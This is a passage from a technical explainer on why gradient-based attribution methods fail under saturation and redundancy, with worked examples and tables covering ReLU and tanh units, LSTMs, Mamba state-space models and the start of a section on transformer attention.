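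In a notebook for a Stanford course, Potts (2022) runs a similar function, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, through the Captum library. The output is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$. Gradient-times-input is zero at both points, because the input is zero at $x = 0$ and the slope is zero at $x = 2$. Plain gradient saliency does worse here, since it gives 1 at $x = 0$, where the input contributed nothing, and 0 at $x = 2$, where the input produced the output.

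A smooth function such as tanh saturates gradually. It rises steeply near zero and flattens as its output approaches 1. Suppose a unit computes $\tanh(ux)$, where $u$ is a weight and the input is $x = 1$. The true change in output from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ is $\tanh(u)$. The gradient at $x = 1$ is $u(1 - \tanh^2 u)$, which is also the gradient-times-input score because the input is 1.

| Weight $u$ | True change | Gradient-times-input | Ratio |
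|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.420 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.0000036 | 0.0000036 |

The ratio is $2u / \sinh(2u)$, which falls roughly exponentially as $u$ grows. The score rises until $u$ is about 0.77, then falls even though the output keeps rising. A user who sees a score of 0.0000036 in a heatmap would reasonably conclude that the input is irrelevant, even though the unit's entire output depends on it.

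Occlusion handles all these cases correctly because it never uses the slope at $x = 1$. Similar plateaus exist inside language models. *AtP* (2024) found that gradient estimates missed large effects on attention because the attention softmax had saturated.

### Several inputs that each suffice

Occlusion fails too when the inputs are redundant. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs and one hidden unit:

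$$h = \max(0,\; 1 - i_1 - i_2), \qquad y = 1 - h$$

At $(1, 1)$ the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so $h = 0$ and $y = 1$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $h$ is −1, but the ReLU is inactive, so its slope is zero. The chain rule multiplies these derivatives, so both inputs have a gradient of zero and a gradient-times-input score of zero.

If we occlude $i_1$ by setting it to 0, the sum inside the ReLU becomes 0, so $h$ is still 0 and $y$ is still 1. The same happens if we occlude $i_2$ instead. For $h$ to rise to 1 and $y$ to fall to 0, both inputs must be 0. All three methods therefore give each input a score of zero, although the two inputs together move the output from 0 to 1.

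For non-negative inputs, the network computes $\min(1, i_1 + i_2)$, so either input can fill the quota alone. Other input values show how the two causes of saturation differ:

| Input $(i_1, i_2)$ | $y$ | Gradient-times-input | Drop without $i_1$ | Drop without $i_2$ | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
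| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

At $(0.3, 0.3)$ the network is on its slope, and gradient-times-input agrees with occlusion. At $(2, 0)$ a single input has driven the unit onto its plateau, and occlusion detects that input's effect. At $(1, 1)$ the inputs are redundant. Removing just one changes nothing, so no test that removes one at a time can detect either of them. By the definition, the network is therefore saturated with respect to the pair but not with respect to either input alone. At $(1, 0.5)$, an intermediate case, occlusion detects half of the effect.

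The gradient is zero in all three saturated cases, so we can't use it to tell a plateau from redundancy. Redundancy also doesn't always make the gradient zero. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the larger input has a gradient of 1 even though the smaller one could almost replace it.

Text often repeats information. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) studied questions about long visual documents in which the same fact appears in more than one place. For 41–56% of the items where a copy was present, masking the region labelled as the source left the answer intact, but masking every copy changed it. Random masks of the same area changed the answer in only 3.7–10.1% of cases, so damage to the page alone doesn't explain the effect of masking every copy. These items were chosen because the fact had a copy, so the percentages don't measure how often documents in general are redundant.

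Removing a passage can also have little effect because the model already knows the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing passages from a prompt reveals which source a model's claim came from. It used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing one passage at a time scored 0.541–0.667 across six models, and removing the whole context scored 0.619–0.751. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same claim from the remaining passages or from memory. Removing more of the prompt solves only part of this problem, because it can't remove what the model learned in training.

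Another test starts from the reference and adds inputs instead of removing them. In Shrikumar's network, adding either input to $(0, 0)$ raises the output from 0 to 1, so this test finds both. But it fails for a network that needs both inputs, such as $\max(0, i_1 + i_2 - 1)$, where adding one input to $(0, 0)$ leaves the output at 0 and removing one from $(1, 1)$ lowers it from 1 to 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the corresponding result for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Corrupting components in a working run can't find every input to an OR gate, and restoring components in a corrupted run can't find every input to an AND gate.

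### Do second derivatives help?

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) scores tokens for language models using curvature as well as slope, since the slope alone can be uninformative. It states that second-order methods "remain informative even when gradients vanish". This is true at a peak, where the function still curves, but not on a plateau, where the curvature is near zero too.

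The argument for HETA is that when the gradient is zero, the curvature term of the Taylor expansion must account for the whole change. This is correct, but the second derivatives in that term are evaluated at an unknown point $\xi$, whereas HETA computes them at the input. On a plateau, the gradient is zero both at the input and near it, so the second derivatives at the input are zero too.

The paper's own examples show the problem. For $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(0, 0)$, the gradient and second derivatives are all zero, but moving $x_1$ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. Another example is the softplus function $\log(1 + e^z)$, a smooth version of the ReLU. At $z = -10$, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. Moving to $z = 2$ raises the output by 2.13, but a second-order Taylor expansion predicts a rise of only 0.004.

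The tanh unit makes it possible to see where curvature starts to fail. The table adds the second-derivative term to the earlier estimates.

| Weight $u$ | True change | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.484 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.141 | 0.414 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.0000036 | 0.000032 |

At $u = 0.5$ the extra term removes about two-thirds of the error. At $u = 2$ it helps, but more than half of the change is still missing. At $u = 8$ it makes the estimate nine times larger, but still far too small to be useful. Since tanh is smooth, higher-order terms do eventually recover the missing change, but the first ten terms of the expansion there add up to only 15% of the true change.

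Higher-order derivatives don't solve the problem for a ReLU network on a plateau. Near $(1, 1)$, Shrikumar's network gives exactly the same output as a function that always returns 1. The two functions therefore have the same derivatives of every order there, and a method that uses only those derivatives must give them the same scores. To tell them apart, the method would have to evaluate the network at another input or look at its internal activations.

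Researchers who want second derivatives from ReLU networks usually have to change the network first. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) points out that methods based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, detect no interactions in these networks, so it replaces each ReLU with a softplus after training. *H-Sets* (2026) does the same with a different smooth function.

Smoothing the ReLU can recover some of the lost credit, but only if the smoothing is wide enough to change the gradient at the input. Suppose we replace the ReLU in Shrikumar's network with $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$, which gets closer to a ReLU as $\beta$ grows. With $\beta = 1$, the first-order scores at $(1, 1)$ add up to 0.54, and adding the second-order term brings the total to 0.93, close to the true change of 1. But the smoothed network outputs 0.69 at $(1, 1)$ instead of 1, so the scores partly explain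 a different function. With $\beta = 10$, the output is almost exactly 1, but the total falls to 0.001 even with the second-order term.

Curvature is useful when a function bends steadily between the input and the reference. For $10x - x^2$ at $x = 5$, the second-derivative term supplies exactly the 25 that the gradient misses. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) applies the same correction to attribution patching. It splits the error into a quadratic part and a smaller cubic remainder. Computing the quadratic part takes only one Hessian-vector product, which gives the curvature along a single direction without computing the full Hessian. The correction works when the cubic remainder is small, but for the tanh unit at $u = 8$, nearly all of the error is in that remainder.

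HETA's good test results don't show that second derivatives can find an input on a plateau, because its full score also includes the effect of masking each token. Masking is a form of occlusion, so it can find such an input whatever the second derivatives are. With the curvature term alone, HETA scored 2.89 on one of the paper's faithfulness measures, compared with 9.78 for the full version.

### Saturation at the output

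A network can also look saturated because of the number we choose to explain. A probability can't rise above 1, so it flattens as the model becomes confident. If $p$ is the probability of a class and $z$ is its logit, then with the other logits fixed

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial z} = p(1 - p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The second formula is the first divided by $p$.

| Probability $p$ | Slope of $p$ | Slope of $\log p$ | Slope of the logit |
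|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

As a function of the logit, the probability is nearly flat when it is close to 0 or 1, while the log-probability is nearly flat only when the probability is close to 1. The backward pass multiplies by this slope before it reaches the rest of the network, so a confident prediction shrinks every gradient score. Taking the gradient of the logit instead avoids this multiplication.

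The choice of target can create redundancy between inputs. Suppose a classifier's single logit starts at 0 and each of two words in a review adds 6 to it. The logit is then 12, which gives a probability of 0.999994. Removing one word lowers the probability only to 0.9975, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. Either word alone produces nearly the full probability, so on the probability scale occlusion gives each word a score of 0.0025 and gradient-times-input gives each 0.00004. On the logit scale, both methods give each word its correct score of 6.

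For a classifier with a single logit, explaining the probability instead of the logit multiplies all the scores in a prompt by the same small number. This doesn't change their ranking, and a heatmap that rescales the scores looks the same. The shrinkage matters when comparing scores between prompts or counting only scores above a fixed threshold. In low-precision arithmetic, a probability very close to 1 may round to exactly 1, which makes every score zero.

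For any number of classes, the gradient of $p$ at a given input is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) compared the two gradients on image classifiers and, with few exceptions, found no noticeable difference.

The gradients of a probability and a logit can differ in more than size when there are many classes. For class $c$,

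$$\nabla \log p_c = \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \,(\nabla z_c - \nabla z_k)$$

The gradient of the log-probability therefore measures a word's effect on the chosen class relative to its rivals, with the most likely rivals weighted most heavily. The logit's own gradient, $\nabla z_c$, doesn't include the rivals, so a word that raises every logit equally gets a nonzero score from the logit but a score of zero from the log-probability.

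The evidence from image classifiers still favours logits on the whole. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested whether attribution methods can find a trigger planted in an image. Gradient methods performed considerably differently with logits than with probabilities, and they located the trigger better with logits.

Logit gradients can also mislead, because adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that quantity depends on the input. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) used this to alter an image classifier so that its logits depended strongly on one corner of the last pooling layer. The heatmaps for logits became badly distorted, while the predictions and the heatmaps for probabilities stayed the same. The difference between two logits avoids this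 problem because the added quantity cancels, and it avoids softmax saturation because it is taken before the softmax. For language models, this makes it a better target than a single logit whenever there is a sensible alternative token to compare with.

Second derivatives don't repair saturation at the output either. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, worked out the curvature of the training loss, $-\log p$ for the correct class, in a ReLU classifier:

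$$H = W\,(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top})\,W^{\top}$$

Here $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, and $W$ contains the gradients of the logits. The logits have no curvature away from the kinks, so all the curvature there comes from the softmax. When one probability approaches 1, the matrix in the middle approaches zero.

Singla and colleagues proved that, for a confident prediction among many classes, the curvature that remains points almost entirely along the gradient, so including it hardly changes the explanation. In their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 classifier, the first-order and second-order explanations were similar when the classifier was confident but could differ substantially when it wasn't. They conjectured that the second-order explanation is more faithful when the classifier is uncertain. HETA also takes second derivatives of a log-probability,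 so the softmax shrinks its curvature term in the same way for confident predictions.

### The first measurements on trained networks

Explaining the logit instead of the probability helps only if the softmax causes the flatness, and Sundararajan and colleagues found in 2016 that it often isn't the cause. Their results are dated, since they tested an image classifier with a 2014 architecture and a recurrent language model, not transformers. But they showed that saturation isn't limited to small examples.

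An image network classified a photo as a reflex camera with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on the background, those areas were blacked out. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the large gradients were still outside the camera. The gradient had evidently highlighted pixels that the network didn't need.

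To look for saturation directly, they took thirty random images and multiplied all the pixel values by a number $\alpha$, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off for every image, even those whose final probability was well below 1. For most images, this happened at about $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers also levelled off, which rules out the softmax as the only cause.

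The slope of the curve $S(\alpha x)$ at the original image, where $\alpha = 1$, is the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores, as in the derivation of Euler's theorem. If the curve is flat there, the scores add up to nearly zero, even though the output is far from its value for a black image. Large positive and negative scores could cancel to produce this result. For the camera image, however, cancellation was not the main reason, because the average size of the gradients was close to zero at normal brightness and much larger in the dim versions.

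A network that recognises objects in dim light should give a flat curve in this experiment, because changing the brightness preserves an object's shape. The curve shows that the output is insensitive to brightness, but it doesn't show which pixels are decisive or whether they are redundant.

They also found saturation in two other kinds of network. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the flat region was small, between about $\alpha = 0.9$ and 1. For a language model, they scaled the embeddings of the first ten words in 20 passages and tracked the probability of the next word. All but one of the curves started near zero, moved around in the middle and became flat near $\alpha = 1$.

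In one example, the language model predicted "than" with probability 0.53 after "the shareholders claimed more". The gradient score for "more" was −0.0009, while its integrated gradients score was 0.66. At a probability of 0.53, the slope of the softmax is almost at its maximum of 0.25, so an overconfident output can't explain the tiny gradient. In another passage, the token "ual" appeared twice, and integrated gradients gave its first occurrence the highest score for predicting the second, while the gradient ranked "after" above that first occurrence.

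Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that the gradients for important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well. By then, the input is far from the decision boundary, where the predicted class would change. This would explain how an accurate network can be saturated, even though saturation makes training difficult because small gradients mean small updates to the weights.

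They offered this only as a hypothesis, but the formulas above make it plausible. The gradient of the usual training loss, $-\log p$, with respect to the correct logit has a size proportional to $1 - p$, so training stops pushing that logit up only once the model is already confident. Similarly, if training gradually raises the tanh unit's weight from 0.5 to 8, the unit responds to the input more and more reliably, while the input's gradient-times-input score rises a little and then falls almost to zero.

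## What goes wrong in recurrent networks?

A recurrent network processes a sequence one position at a time and stores information about earlier positions in a vector called its state. The classic design is the long short-term memory network (LSTM). Almost everything in an LSTM passes through functions that level off at both ends, so the gradient with respect to an input can shrink to nearly zero in many places.

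### Where an LSTM goes flat

At step $t$, an LSTM combines the new input $x_t$ with its previous output $h_{t-1}$:

$$i_t = \sigma(z^i_t), \quad f_t = \sigma(z^f_t), \quad o_t = \sigma(z^o_t), \quad \tilde{c}_t = \tanh(z^c_t)$$

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

Each $z$ is a weighted sum of $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ plus a bias, with its own weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ rises from 0 to 1, so $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ act as gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}$ to keep, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory to pass on.

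The two tanh functions flatten like the single tanh unit discussed earlier. The gates cause more trouble because they control what happens to content from other tokens. A gate's slope is close to zero when the gate is almost fully open or shut, just as a probability's slope is close to zero near 0 and 1.

For example, suppose the memory holds the value 5 from earlier words, and a new token has a feature $x = 1$ that controls the forget gate through $f = \sigma(10 - 20x)$. The gate closes to 0.00005, which erases almost all of the 5. If $x$ were 0, the gate would be at 0.99995 and the memory would keep almost all of it. The token therefore changes the memory by almost −5, but its gradient-times-input score is only −0.0045. With a softer gate, $f = \sigma(3 - 6x)$, the true change is −4.5 and the score is −1.4, still less than a third of the true change.

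To retain information for a long time, an LSTM needs forget gates close to 1, since a gate of 0.5 halves the memory at every step. Values close to 1 lie in the flat region of the sigmoid, where the derivative is small. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) and *Fast Saturating Gate for Learning Long Time Scales with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022) treat this as a training problem, but the small derivative also causes gradient-based attribution to give too little credit to the token that set the gate.

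A saturated gate does no harm to attribution if the input doesn't determine the gate's value. If a large bias holds a gate at 1 for every input, no token should get credit for opening it, and a derivative of zero is correct. An open forget gate even helps, because the gradient passes back through the memory without shrinking. The number of saturated gates in a network therefore doesn't measure how much credit is missing.

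### Gradients that fade over time

Gradients can also shrink simply because a token is far from the output. Along the direct path through the memory, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate:

$$\frac{\partial c_T}{\partial c_t} = f_{t+1}\, f_{t+2} \cdots f_T$$

With every forget gate at 0.95, the factor after 50 steps is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.08. With gates at 0.99 it is 0.61.

If the gates stay at 0.95 whatever the early token is, a token that added 1 to the memory contributes only 0.08 to it 50 steps later, and occluding the token would change the memory by 0.08. The score is small because little of the token's contribution remains in the memory, not because of saturation.

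A gradient can also fade over time even when the network still retains the input. One example is a recurrent unit without gates, $h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + 3x_t)$, which starts at zero and receives a 1 followed by nine zeros. The first input switches the unit on, and it stays on. After ten steps its value is 0.995, whereas without that first input it would be 0. Yet the derivative with respect to the first input is a product of ten factors of about 0.03, or roughly $10^{-15}$. The unit is saturated at every step, so the score shrinks the longer the unit retains the input.

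### Tests on networks with known workings

In a trained network, it is hard to tell whether a low score is wrong, because nobody knows exactly how the network works. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoids this problem by using small LSTMs with weights set by hand. It compares five methods: occlusion, gradient saliency, gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The inputs were one-hot letters, the target was a logit, and each token's score was the signed sum over its cells.

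The first network determines whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its one memory cell goes up by 0.46 for each a and down by 0.46 for each b. Large biases hold all the gates open, so their saturation is harmless. Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients correctly gave a's positive scores and b's negative ones.

Gradient saliency gave every token a score of zero because it summed signed derivatives, not because of saturation. For the string "aaabb", the derivative at every position is 0.32 for the a-cell and −0.32 for the b-cell, and these cancel because the network treats the two letters as exact opposites. The L2 norm would give every token 0.45, and gradient-times-input gives 0.32 for each a and −0.32 for each b.

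This network does saturate if the string is long enough. After ten a's, the memory is at 4.6 and the final tanh is nearly flat, so gradient-times-input attributes only about 0.00015 to each a. Occluding one a changes the logit by only 0.0003, because the other nine are sufficient. This is the kind of redundancy described earlier.

The second task is to detect whether a string contains any of four subsequences (*a* then *b*, *b* then *c*, *c* then *d*, or *d* then *c*), whose letters need not be adjacent. Hao built two networks for it. The first counts letters, and uses the input gate to count a *b* only if an *a* came before it. In "accb", the *a* opens the gate and the *b* supplies the content.

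A weight $u$ controls how saturated the network is. Hao raised it from 0.6 to 64 and published the resulting heatmaps. The gradient-times-input scores below follow from the published weights. Removing either the a or the b brings the logit to zero, so occlusion assigns each one the full logit as its score.

| $u$ | Logit | Gradient-times-input for a | Gradient-times-input for b |
|---|---|---|---|
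| 0.6 | 0.15 | 3.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.004 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.000008 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.76 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.76 | ≈ 0 | 0.0000015 |

The a loses its credit long before the b does. At $u = 1$ the heatmap would suggest that the b alone produced the output, and at $u = 8$ the heatmap is blank. The first row shows the opposite error. There the gate is only partly open and its slope is steep, so the a scores 23 times the logit. (At this setting the network also gets the string wrong, because its fixed score for the other class is 0.25.)

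Integrated gradients still gave nonzero scores at $u = 64$, but its heatmaps differed between $u = 8$, 16 and 64. Hao took this as evidence that nearly identical networks can get different explanations in practice. Numerical error is a more likely cause, because exact integration would give the a about 0.5 and the b about 0.27 at all three settings. As $u$ grows, the output rises only in a smaller part of the path from zero to the input (the first 4% at $u = 64$), and an average over too few points misses much of the rise.

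The second network for this task gives the same classifications but works like a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. Its forget gate is always shut, so earlier letters affect later steps only by determining which input gates open. These gates are saturated, and gradient saliency, gradient-times-input and LRP all assigned credit only to the last letter. Occlusion had a different problem, because replacing a letter with zeros resets the network to its starting state and so also erases the effect of every earlier letter.

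Hao compared the methods with an ablation test on 100 random strings, repeatedly removing the highest-scoring letter and recomputing the scores until no target pair remained. The table shows the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Counting-based network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient-times-input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
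| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Gradient-times-input did reasonably well on the counting-based network, but Hao's standard setting for that network was $u = 0.7$, the only value in the previous table that gives both letters sensible scores. On the automaton network, the method did no better than removing letters at random.

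The last network reads an unfinished string of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket must come next. It keeps the unclosed brackets in a stack, and a tanh unit stores the top of the stack. When the network reads an opening bracket, this unit receives an input of 100 or more. Software rounds the tanh of such a large input to exactly 1, so the computed derivative is zero. All three gradient methods gave every token in every string a score of zero.

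For integrated gradients, this must again be numerical error, because completeness requires its exact scores to add up to about 0.76 for the correct bracket. LRP did highlight the matching bracket, since it doesn't use the slope of the tanh.

However, LRP had trouble with saturated gates in the counting task. It passes credit back through the running count in proportion to the count's value, so when the count returns to zero, earlier letters get no credit. This happened in 99.8% of test strings with gates at 0.999994, but in only 0.2% with gates at 0.982, because the count then doesn't return exactly to zero.

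The gates in these networks are much closer to 0 and 1 than a trained LSTM would normally need. These examples prove that a network can solve a task perfectly while its gradients fail to identify the decisive tokens, but they don't show how often this happens in trained networks.

### Vanishing saliency in trained LSTMs

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied trained LSTMs on time series. They argue that the gradient fades because each step multiplies it by approximately

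$$o_t\,(1 - \tanh^2 c_t)\, f_t$$

The factor $f_t$ is the derivative with respect to the old memory $c_{t-1}$. Using it as the derivative with respect to the old output $h_{t-1}$ makes the fading look much worse than it has to be. Content can stay in the memory from one step to the next without passing through the output gate and the final tanh each time. On this direct path, the gradient is multiplied by $f_t$ alone at each step, and by $o_T(1 - \tanh^2 c_T)$ only once, at the end.

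With $f = 0.95$, $o = 0.5$ and $c = 1$ throughout, their formula gives a gradient of about $10^{-35}$ after 50 steps, while the direct path gives 0.016. They are right that the forget gate controls how much gradient survives, but an LSTM with forget gates close to 1 can preserve it over long distances.

Their experiments are better evidence. They generated series of random noise, each with 100 steps and 100 features per step. In each series, they added 1 to a box of cells for one class or subtracted 1 for the other. The box was in steps 0–30, 30–70 or 70–100. Only the box carries information about the class, so an accurate network must be using it. They measured the overlap between the saliency map and the absolute values of the input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows this overlap, followed by the network's accuracy.

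| Network | Early box | Middle box | Late box |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM with max-pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 (100%) | 0.048 (100%) | 0.045 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The middle box is a better test of saliency than the early box, even though the early-box result looks like the clearest failure. The plain LSTM had not learned the early-box task. Its accuracy was 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%, so a map that ignores the box is probably right. On the middle-box task, the LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, yet the overlap was 0.000, and the sample map from Ismail and colleagues highlights only the last few steps.

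The overlap score depends on the size of the saliency values as well as their pattern, so a map with the right pattern but tiny values scores close to zero. It also compares the map with the input's noise, so even a perfect map of the box would score well below 1. A second measure compares the map with the box itself and gives a blank map a distance of exactly 1. For the middle box, the distance was 1.003 for the plain LSTM and 0.891 for input-cell attention, so even the best map was only modestly better than a blank one.

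Fading over time can't explain all the low scores either. Max-pooling takes the largest value of each output feature across all the steps, which gives early inputs a short path to the classifier. The max-pooling network solved the early-box task, but its overlap was still only 0.002. Redundancy may be part of the reason, because many cells in the box carry the same signal and the output depends little on any one of them.

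*Input-cell attention*, the remedy that Ismail and colleagues propose, changes what the LSTM reads. At each step it receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far, instead of only the current one:

$$M_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^{\top})\right) X_t$$

Here $X_t$ contains the inputs up to step $t$, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned weights. The last step then has a direct connection to every input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain of memories. Using this only for the last ten steps made saliency last longer than in a plain LSTM, but it still vanished eventually.

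They also tested the method on brain scans from people performing different tasks, where the network had to identify the task. Each series ended with a rest period, and networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the cells in the plain LSTM's top tenth by saliency came from the rest period. Removing that tenth lowered the plain LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the cells that the input-cell attention network ranked highest lowered it by 6%. This is their strongest evidence because it shows that the plain LSTM relied on cells that its own saliency map did not rank highly.

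But input-cell attention can't improve the explanation of an existing LSTM, because it requires training a different network. It is also unreliable when combined with other designs. Adding max-pooling cut its overlap on the middle box from 0.124 to 0.015. When the box's position varied between series, its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary self-attention.

### State-space models

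State-space models such as Mamba are a newer kind of recurrent network, and some language models use them in place of transformers. In simplified form, each layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

where the entries of $A_t$ lie between 0 and 1. In Mamba, the current input determines $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. *Mamba* (2023) proves that in the simplest case this reduces to a single sigmoid gate:

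$$g_t = \sigma(\mathrm{Linear}(x_t)), \qquad h_t = (1 - g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

A token that sets $g_t$ close to 1 erases the old state but, as in the LSTM example, receives almost no attribution for doing so.

In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) tested gradient-times-input on three Mamba language models that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They compared removing the lowest-scoring words first with removing the highest-scoring words first. A random ranking should give a difference of about zero. Gradient-times-input gave differences of 0.078, −0.106 and −0.043, so it did about as badly as chance.

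Attribution can also go wrong for reasons other than saturation. The scores stop adding up to the output in three places: the activation function, the dependence of $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ on the input, and the multiplication by a gate, which counts the same credit twice. A gate on the steep part of its curve can also give its token far too much credit, as happened with the a in "accb" at $u = 0.6$.

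To fix this, they treat the gates and coefficients as constants during the backward pass and then compute gradient-times-input as usual, except at the multiplication by the output gate, where they halve the gradient. With all three corrections, the smallest model scored 1.978. Without the correction for $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ it scored 0.577, while leaving out either of the others lowered the score much less. But this method gives a token no credit for changing those coefficients, so a token whose only role is to clear the memory would still score zero. The method improves the ranking of words by removing unreliable gate credit, but it doesn't recover the credit lost to saturation.

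*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) adapts DeepLIFT to Mamba and divides the effect of each product among its factors, so the coefficients keep their share of the credit. On two Mamba-based image classifiers, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores typically missed the logit by 82% and 86%. The MambaLIFT scores added up almost exactly and ranked pixels much better.

However, their scores for the coefficients didn't predict the effect of resetting them to their reference values. The rank correlation between score and effect was −0.09, compared with 0.29 for the content that enters the state. So making the scores add up doesn't establish how much credit a gate should get.

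Gradient fading over time is easier to interpret in Mamba than in an LSTM. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved that the derivative of a layer's output with respect to an earlier input shrinks exponentially with distance. Within one layer, later coefficients don't depend on the earlier token, so the effect of replacing that token on the later state shrinks by exactly the same factor. Distance therefore reduces the token's true effect but doesn't make gradient-times-input a worse estimate of it. This may not hold in a stack of layers, where the coefficients of deeper layers also depend on earlier tokens.

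Tests of whole models suggest that the forgetting is real. Wang and colleagues hid a statement in a long document and found that a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters retrieved the statement less accurately when it was near the beginning, while a comparable transformer's accuracy stayed stable. They also trained a small Mamba model to classify images as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels lowered its accuracy from 67.4% to 12.6%, but noise in the first 32 lowered it only to 65.8%. *LaTIM* (2025), which measures how tokens in Mamba models affect one another, also suggests that a sparse and decaying focus on relevant tokens may limit recall.

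Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, suspect that attribution methods exaggerate the importance of tokens close to the point where the model makes its decision. They studied a video classifier that reads the frames backwards, so the first frame is closest to that point. On 300 clips, a relevance method based on MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67.0% of cases, and Layer-CAM, a gradient-based method, did so in 86.7%. Their own method did so in 28.0%, while chance would be about 6%.

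The method holds the coefficients fixed and multiplies what each token adds to the state by all the later decay factors, which gives the token's exact share of the final state in that layer. But it also divides each frame's score by a measure of how easily any content at that position could reach the output, so the division itself causes part of the drop to 28.0%. In tests that removed and restored frames, the method scored only slightly better than MambaLRP on the same kind of clips (0.144 against 0.139), and worse on another dataset. The classifier may really depend heavily on the first frame.

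A score can also fade because it was computed for the wrong quantity. In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) first measured how strongly each image patch affected the final state of a Mamba-based classifier, and found the influence concentrated in the corners of the image, where the scans start and end. But such classifiers usually average the outputs from all positions, so an early patch can affect the decision even if it no longer affects the final state. Mabrok and Zafari therefore measured each patch's effect on this average instead.

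## What flattens the gradient in transformers?

Attention connects each position in a transformer directly to the others, and skip connections carry each position's vector around every layer, so the gradient has short paths back to the input instead of a long chain of memories. But attention computes its weights with a softmax, which saturates much as an LSTM's gates do. Normalisation layers can also bring gradient-times-input to zero, even where nothing has saturated.

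### The gradient of one attention score

An attention head computes its output for one position at a time. It takes the dot product of that position's query vector with the key vector of each position it can read from. These dot products are the *attention scores* $a_j$. The softmax converts the scores into *attention weights* $s_j$, which are positive and add up to 1. The output $o$ is a weighted sum of the *values* $v_j$, vectors that carry each position's content:

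$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_j s_j v_j$$

A token can therefore affect a head through its value, which supplies content, and through its key or query, which influences what content the head copies.

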